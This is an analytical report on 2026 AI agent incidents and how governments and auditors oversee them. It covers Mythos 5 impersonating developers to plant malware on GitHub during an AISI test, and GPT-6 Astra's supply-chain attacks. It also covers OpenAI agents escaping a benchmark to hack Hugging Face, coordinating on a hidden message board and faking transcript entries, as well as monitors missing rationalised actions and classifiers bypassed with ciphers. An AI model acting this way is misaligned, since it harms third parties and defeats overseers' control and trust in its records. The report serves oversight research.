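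The design of the test also contributed to agents going out of scope. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going out of scope as the only way to solve the task. But in some runs an agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. Those instructions could leave it unclear whether an agent was allowed to download a tool from an unlisted website, but it is harder to see how they allowed impersonating people to get malware into a stranger's software.

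A month before the incident, Anthropic (2026) had rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 (the risk from a model acting against its operators' wishes) "very low". The incident doesn't disprove that rating, since AISI had removed safeguards and no known harm followed. But an official who had read only the rating would not have expected fake identities.

### Why Mythos 5 carried on

The simplest explanation is that the model thought everything was simulated, but its written reasoning only partly supports this. At one point it wrote that it was more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

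AISI tested this explanation in a follow-up study published on 23 October and described by The Indian Express (2026). Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edits did not reduce the rate of attacks, as they should have if the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated. When asked, the model would agree that the attack was harmful and then go ahead with it.

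AISI calls this *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task. The most persuasive evidence is that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking that real targets were simulated, but never for thinking that targets were real. A merely confused model would probably have made both kinds of mistake. Mythos 5 also reasoned this way more often than less capable Anthropic models did.

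One reason for caution is that a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its actions. AISI says that finding the cause of those actions would take further experiments and more information about training. Another reason is that the warnings were part of an experiment, so a model that disbelieved them may have been right. AISI acknowledges that the models might have acted differently because of signs that they were in a simulation.

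Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, for which it restarted models from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83 percent is higher than the 21 percent in the original runs partly because every replay started in a situation that had already led to an attack. If only one run in ten reached such a point, and 83 percent of those led to an attack, attacks would occur in about 8 percent of all runs. The comparison between models is more useful because they all faced the same situation, so the gap must come largely from differences between the models.

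Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified. These statements can both be true if the company runs several monitors, though the second shows the risk of relying on only one. Anthropic also accepted that the underlying failures may not be limited to cyber tests, the only kind AISI's study covered.

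### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI used what it had learned to build a safer test, which it ran on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. The agents worked in a sealed environment with a simulated internet, again with the cyber filters off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, each agent began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the test started at the point where it might look for another way in.

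GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people use, in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). All of these attacks were on targets outside the test's scope. The first two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs per model. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons.

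GPT-6 Astra behaved better than the older models in one respect: it often asked for permission before attacking, which they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have said no, so the 29.2 percent figure partly reflects AISI's choice of reply. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and the model still occasionally completed an attack. The rate under this stricter wording is more relevant to a company that gives its agents clear instructions.

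OpenAI reports a seemingly opposite result from its tests of web browsing and office work, in which GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. I think both results can be true, since an agent can be more careful with an employer's files and also more ready to attack strangers when it fails at a hacking task. But a single score for "good behaviour" would average the two, and the models' ranking would depend on how many tasks of each kind were included.

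### Recognising a test

AISI says the main limitation of this result is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation. Developers face the same problem, and in recent system cards they discuss evaluation awareness as a limit on what their tests can show. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI adds that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. Measurements of awareness usually rely on what a model writes, so they can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

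A model that knows it is being watched may behave better, but it may also behave worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. The reasons that Mythos 5 wrote down were of the second kind. A test can therefore overstate a dangerous tendency as well as understate it, so officials can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the test result.

Some behaviour appears only over long periods of ordinary work. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The institute still considers testing before release necessary, but argues that control should depend mainly on gradual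 release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

### What the incident did to testing

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, with three changes described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access, which staff must now justify each time. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. It also added checks to its test design to confirm that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. Staff have searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour they might have missed.

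These changes were clearly needed, since the maintainer on GitHub never agreed to take part in a government experiment, but they also make the tests less like real use. AISI ran its December tests on the Zero Energy range with the internet off, as Mathur notes, so no agent there could have bothered a stranger. But many customers give their agents internet access, and an offline test can't show what an agent would do with it.

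The missing connection is also a clue that the agent is in a test, and there may be many others. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and took some precautions to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

Live monitoring also has a drawback. If a monitor stops every run at the first forbidden step, testers learn how often an agent starts an attack but not how often it would have finished or stopped on its own. They could report attempted attacks instead, but those figures wouldn't be comparable with earlier counts of completed attacks.

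An imitation internet, with invented people and projects, avoids some of these problems. AISI thinks it can scale up its September method considerably, but the method starts from incidents that have already happened. AISI describes how to find new kinds of failure as an urgent and open question.

### The case against relying on behaviour

In the May 2026 position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, however well run, can't support the most important safety claims. One reply is that such tests still rule out some failures, but the strength of that reply depends on which step of the argument it addresses.

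Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and say that governments now want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't start to escape human control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. This is somewhat overstated, since a company can comply with California's SB 53, for example, without proving that its model has no hidden objective. The paper itself distinguishes what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify. Still, when a developer concludes that a risk is low, it is making a claim about what its model won't do, and officials have to decide whether to believe it. Tests that rule out some failures help them decide, but the developer's claim usually covers more failures than the tests ruled out.

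Behavioural tests observe only a model's outputs, not what happens inside it, but testers can use them to rule out explanations as well as failures. For example, AISI changed one fact in the summary it gave Mythos 5, and the attacks continued. This was good evidence against the idea that the model simply didn't know its target was real, though AISI acknowledges that the experiment couldn't show what did drive the model.

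The central premise is that a model that hides a bad tendency during tests produces the same test results as a model that never had it. If the model hides the tendency perfectly, no number of clean results could tell the two apart. But not every unsafe model will hide perfectly, and the reply to the argument is strongest on this point. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra both misbehaved in tests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests can show that a model has a capability and are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias. They object to treating clean results as proof that something is absent.

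Finally, they argue that evidence from inside the model is necessary, though not yet sufficient. *Interpretability* researchers try to understand a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. One of their simpler tools is the *linear probe*, a statistical classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But researchers can check a probe's accuracy only if they already know which responses were deceptive, so they still need behavioural evidence.

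Seth and Sankarapu propose less than their paper's title suggests. They want laws to limit reliance on behavioural evidence, and they want developers to expand evaluators' existing voluntary access to include probes and comparisons of a model before and after training. That seems a sensible response to the argument. Officials would still be wrong to ignore behavioural tests, because a failed test can be very informative even when a pass is not.

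### How much a pass should reassure anyone

Suppose that, before any test, an official thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be unsafe and 800 safe. Safe models pass the test 99 percent of the time, so 792 of them pass and 8 fail. How much a pass should reassure the official depends on how many of the unsafe models also pass.

| | Unsafe models pass 90% of the time | Unsafe models pass 10% of the time |
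|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass | 180 | 20 |
| Safe models that pass | 792 | 792 |
| Chance that a model that passed is unsafe | 180 of 972, or 18.5% | 20 of 812, or 2.5% |
| Chance that a model that failed is unsafe | 20 of 28, or 71% | 180 of 188, or 96% |

If most unsafe models pass the test, a pass lowers the official's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe only from 20 percent to 18.5 percent. If few unsafe models pass, it lowers the estimate to 2.5 percent. A developer could announce the same result in both cases, that its model passed a test which safe models pass 99 percent of the time. A failure raises the estimate sharply in both columns. Even on the test that most unsafe models pass, it rises from 20 percent to 71 percent.

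Running more tests helps only if different tests miss different unsafe models. Suppose an unsafe model has a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten tests, and the results are independent. It then has about a 35 percent chance of passing all ten, and passing them all lowers the chance that a model is unsafe to about 9 percent. If instead 180 of the 200 unsafe models recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the chance that a model with a clean record is unsafe stays at about 20 percent, however many tests the developer adds.

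The most important number in this calculation is therefore the share of unsafe models that pass, which developers rarely know. Researchers can estimate it by training models to have a hidden objective and asking testers to find that objective. Seth and Sankarapu describe an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team that had no access to the data. Models made unsafe on purpose may be easier to catch than models that became unsafe by accident, so the estimate could be too low.

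The results for linear probes suggest that passing a test might become more informative. If a probe-based test of whole models missed only 5 percent of unsafe models and wrongly failed 1 percent of safe ones, a pass would lower the chance that a model is unsafe from 20 percent to about 1.2 percent. Nobody has shown that probes work this well on whole models outside the researchers' own scenarios. Outside evaluators also couldn't run such a test with their usual access, because it requires the model's weights and a record of its internal activity.

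## Incident reports

A test can miss a failure that nobody thought to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. Some agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe that an agent guessed the company might host the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them. ExploitGym's designers did not build it to test whether a model would attack another company to get the answers.

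Officials are supposed to learn about such events from incident reports. California and the EU already require developers to file them, and New York will from January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. But California's government concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was not serious enough for its law to require a report.

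### What developers must report

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Largely the same | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
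| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
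| What the public gets | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Yearly reports by the office | Nothing that Article 55 requires |

The Californian entries come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's deadline, and the local news article *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) mentions the yearly public reports. The European deadlines are in the code of practice, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarise them.

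Three of California's four incident categories require actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured nobody, so probably only the fourth category, deception of the developer, could have applied. Lawyers could argue about whether an agent that escapes a test environment through a software flaw has "deceived" anyone. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the state considered the attack below the threshold and that the law also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

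The European rules look more likely to cover an attack like this one, since a model that hacks a company may well have caused a serious cybersecurity breach. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the reporting criteria partly open. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports (2025) covers the separate duty on suppliers of high-risk systems and leaves out general-purpose models.

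A California incident report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York's form will have the same four items, according to IRMI. Neither state asks how long the model had been running or how many similar runs had gone well. Officials would need that information to work out how often such incidents happen.

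### What authorities have published

California has a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents. In May 2026, the Cal OES page about the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gave no figures for reports received.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. There are so few large developers that even a short description might identify the company, so the first report may contain little more than a count.

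A lawsuit has revealed more about AI incidents than the reporting system has. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. These allegations are unproven, and the higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The attorney general's office told the Los Angeles Times that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

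If the complaint is right, the public knew of about a third of OpenAI's incidents. A rival that had 40 such incidents and published them all would look worse than OpenAI, with 40 public incidents to OpenAI's 27, even though it had at most half as many in total.

### How long governments took to find out

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it came out | Delay | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
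| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July | 7 days from the first action | The victim |
| OpenAI agent opens non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | 84 days | The developer |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | The developer |
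| Agents that Reuters tied to OpenAI hijack a German website | May | 4 September | 3 to 4 months | The press |
| Incident at Google | May | September | 3 to 5 months | The press, after which Google confirmed it |

Except in the Australian case, these are the dates when the public found out. A government may have heard privately before then, which would make the actual delay shorter.

The delay was by far the shortest where the victim noticed the incident. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a technology company, detected the intrusion itself. Victims with less expertise may never notice. No official body was the first to find any of the incidents in the table, though AISI caught its own agents misbehaving that July.

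Sometimes a government learns from an AI company about an incident that affected the government itself. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the disclosure resulted from the company's review of its models' past activity.

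A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between a developer's discovery of an incident and its report to the government. In the Australian case, that was 10 to 40 of the 84 days. The other 44 to 74 days passed before OpenAI learned, in August, what its agent had done on 18 June. To shorten that earlier period, developers have to watch their agents more closely and keep good records. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidance on high-risk systems makes the similar point that evidence is often scattered, and easily lost or overwritten before the supplier hears of an incident.

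Detection seems to have improved since. When another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, the company noticed within minutes, according to California's complaint. But the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

Reporting deadlines also depend on when the reporting period starts. New York's 72 hours start when a developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). If engineers notice something odd on 3 August and the company's lawyers conclude on 24 August that it qualifies, the New York report is due on 27 August. If California counts the discovery from 3 August, its report is due on 18 August, nine days earlier, even though California allows 15 days. The company might argue in California too that it had discovered nothing until the lawyers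 finished.

The report may also not reach the government of the country where the harm occurred. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government and to its own agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or require the developer to tell the victim. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If the Medicare incident had met California's threshold, OpenAI could have reported it to California on time without telling the Australian government.

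### Counting reports without knowing the amount of use

Officials see only the number of reports, which is the product of three factors: how much people use the agents, how often incidents happen per unit of use, and what share of incidents people report.

Suppose they receive 10 reports in a year when agents worked for 1 million hours, and 20 the next year, when agents worked for 4 million. A headline would say that incidents had doubled. But the rate has fallen from 10 per million hours to 5, provided that developers reported the same share of incidents in both years. (Even then, if the true rate had not changed, luck alone would produce a fall at least this large about 6 percent of the time.)

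If the share of incidents that developers reported changed between the two years, these figures alone cannot establish the trend. If developers reported half of all incidents in the first year and a quarter in the second, the true numbers were 20 and 80, and the rate stayed at 20 per million hours. If they reported only a tenth in the second year, there were 200 incidents that year, and the rate rose to 50 per million hours.

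The share of incidents that get reported could easily change this much. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed old activity, and an incident from June surfaced in September. A chart of incidents by the date they became public would show a surge in late summer, even though several of them happened in spring. Fear of the consequences, on the other hand, discourages reporting. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but California's attorney general is now suing OpenAI based partly on a number the company gave investigators. The lawsuit is likely to make other developers more cautious about what they disclose.

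Developers could supply the missing figure on how much AI is used. Anthropic, for example, had roughly 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, which would amount to about 22 million hours of work that month. A single total would still combine work with very different levels of risk, since an hour spent drafting emails is less risky than an hour in a hacking test with the safeguards off. Officials would need separate figures for at least training, testing, internal use and customers' use.

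### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving, and of cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The reports include the place, time, speed, injuries and a description of the crash. NHTSA publishes each report but withholds some details.

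This trigger is much easier to apply than California's for AI, because a company only has to decide whether its software was on, not whether the software caused the crash. Crashes also leave damaged cars, police records and insurance claims, so outsiders have some chance of noticing a missing report. By contrast, an AI agent that reads files it shouldn't may leave no trace that anyone outside the developer would recognise.

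NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash of a car with driver assistance merely because the car needed towing, and they have to report a minor crash of a self-driving vehicle only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. A fall in reports after that month could therefore be due entirely to the new rules.

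The order has never required companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. In the first data on driver assistance, released in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. But Tesla had a very large number of cars with driver assistance on the road. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers heard about crashes mainly from customers. Tesla's high count could reflect more driving, better detection, more dangerous software or some of each. NHTSA warns that the data are not adjusted for these differences.

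An AI regulator that has incident reports but no usage figures can't calculate an incident rate. Researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, because the company publishes its mileage, and they can compare that rate with human drivers'. However, they have to take the mileage on trust, and miles on quiet suburban streets aren't equivalent to miles in a city centre.

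### How to use the reports

One well-documented report can prove that a kind of failure is possible. After July 2026 it was clear that an agent might attack a third party to finish its task, and developers and institutes could design tests for this, as AISI did with its simulated internet. Reports can also help find causes. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and identified two flaws in the software that processes its datasets. Other companies can now check their own systems for the same flaws. Anonymised yearly totals would leave out most of this detail.

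A low count is much weaker evidence, because it may mean that incidents are rare, that developers don't detect them or that the law doesn't cover them. For example, California's first yearly report could accurately list no critical safety incidents for 2026 while the state's lawyers try to prove in court that one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

The state is trying to close that gap. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom told his agencies to work out how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations announced in the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include broader reporting, but the legislature would still have to act.

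OpenAI also wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for possible serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Compulsory monitoring would deal with the longest part of the Australian delay. But the definition is narrow and probably wouldn't cover an agent that invents fake identities to get malicious code into a public project, as Mythos 5 did during AISI's test, unless the code was meant to steal confidential data.

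A broader definition will make the number of reports jump, as reported AI use did when the Census Bureau reworded its question. Officials could prepare by asking developers to classify each incident under both the old and new definitions for a year, and to report how many hours their agents ran. The governor's announcement doesn't mention usage figures, and collecting them now would be far easier than reconstructing them later.

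## Audits, inspections and technical checks of developers' claims

California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of its loss-of-control incidents, which an outsider can check only with access to the company. Depending on the claim, checking it requires access to the company's records, the model or the people who work on it.

Take a developer that says it tested a new model for hacking skill, found the risk acceptable and released it.

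| What an outsider can see | A claim this can settle | A claim this can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The company promised to run the test before release | It ran the test properly |
| Answers to queries | The model can write a working attack, if testers get it to write one | The model has no hidden objective |
| The model's inner workings | The model still has the skill after testers train away its refusals | The model will never deceive its operators |
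| Internal records | Staff ran the test before release and got the published result, if the records are genuine | The records are complete |
| Staff interviews | Someone on the safety team objected to the release | AI has made the company's research a certain number of times faster |

One kind of access can't replace another. An auditor could study a model's weights for a year without learning whether the company ran the test it promised, or read every email in the company without learning what the model can do.

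Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that laws and guidelines seem to rely on with the access that independent testers routinely get. The two did not fully match in any of their seven main examples. They rated California's SB 53 worst, because its claims about catastrophic risk depend on evidence from inside the model that outside testers rarely have. Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing scheme, came closest, since testers can check many of its claims by querying the model. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement about what access testers ought to be able to get.

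Companies sometimes give testers access to parts of a system that customers never see. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for harmful requests. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, including disguising requests with ciphers, and the companies, which had granted the access voluntarily, used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

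### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require developers to give it access to their models. Earlier that year, IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model and that Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said then that the Commission would ensure it had access, if needed, once its powers began.

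The powers work in stages. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these don't resolve its concerns, the Commission can send a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also interview company staff during an investigation (Fortune, 2026) and restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

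The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The Commission didn't name the recipients of the safety questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, so the fact that a company wasn't sent the questions is little evidence about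 its safety.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In those cases, a legal power to demand information from the company is of little use.

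In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any such case may depend on whether the act applies to a model still in testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during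 internal research.

Under the official's reading, if two companies ran the same dangerous test with the same weak barriers, the act would cover only the one whose agent happened to reach Europe. The Commission could step in only after an escape. To examine the barriers beforehand, an inspector would need something closer to the argument about risk assessment.

Staff numbers limit what the Commission can do with these powers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

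### Audit laws and promises

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits. The requirement, in SB 315, starts in 2028, so nobody has yet carried one out under the law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party assessments of developers' safety. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the state's later SB 53 kept much of SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped that requirement.

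Two other Californian bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt with who does the checking. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' models. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol on a state register and that the public have a way to report misconduct.

Developers also made voluntary promises in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor. The value of these promises depends on who chooses the outsiders, which records they see and whether they can publish without permission. An auditor who sees everything but can't publish may help the company improve, but officials still have to rely on the company's account of the results.

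METR's work at Anthropic between August and October is probably the closest published example of embedded evaluation. METR's investigation at OpenAI was shorter but shows the terms of access in unusual detail.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw.

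The investigators' main evidence was a copy of an unauthorised message board, where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

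The transcripts also changed the likely explanation of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators thought an agent had been looking for the benchmark's answers, but METR found that the agents already had a way to produce them. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An official who knew only the first account might conclude that hiding the answers better would have prevented the attack.

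The investigators checked whether their evidence was complete. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way could make almost every agent on the board look like an attacker. After METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether the agent had interacted with the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of activity on the board. Other auditors could use this check, because it compares a company's records with one another and does not assume that the company chose them fairly.

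Some things METR had to take on trust, and others it couldn't examine at all:

- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR saw no sign of redaction, but it couldn't search OpenAI's systems for itself.
- METR couldn't run the research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but a better fake would have been harder to notice.
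- The scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and whether its planned fixes would work.

Three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. METR says the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make the deception clear. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

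OpenAI set many of the terms of METR's investigation. It chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that its agents used unauthorised message boards from May and continued to break into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others.

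METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did over those few days, and much better than OpenAI's account alone. It can't show how often such things happen at OpenAI, because METR wasn't asked to investigate that. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

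### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can mean three weeks of queries or three years with full access. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so that auditors would state how much confidence each audit supports.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
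| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policy and paperwork | Skills that are hard to elicit; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's inner workings, test logs, decision records and staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
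| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

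The biggest practical difference is between AAL-1, where auditors largely accept what the company tells them, and AAL-2, where they gather most of the evidence themselves, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's own tests. If a company ran 20 tests and misreported four, auditors who reran five at random would have a 72 percent chance of picking at least one of the four. If it misreported only one, the chance would be 25 percent, which is why the paper doesn't claim that AAL-2 can detect fraud reliably.

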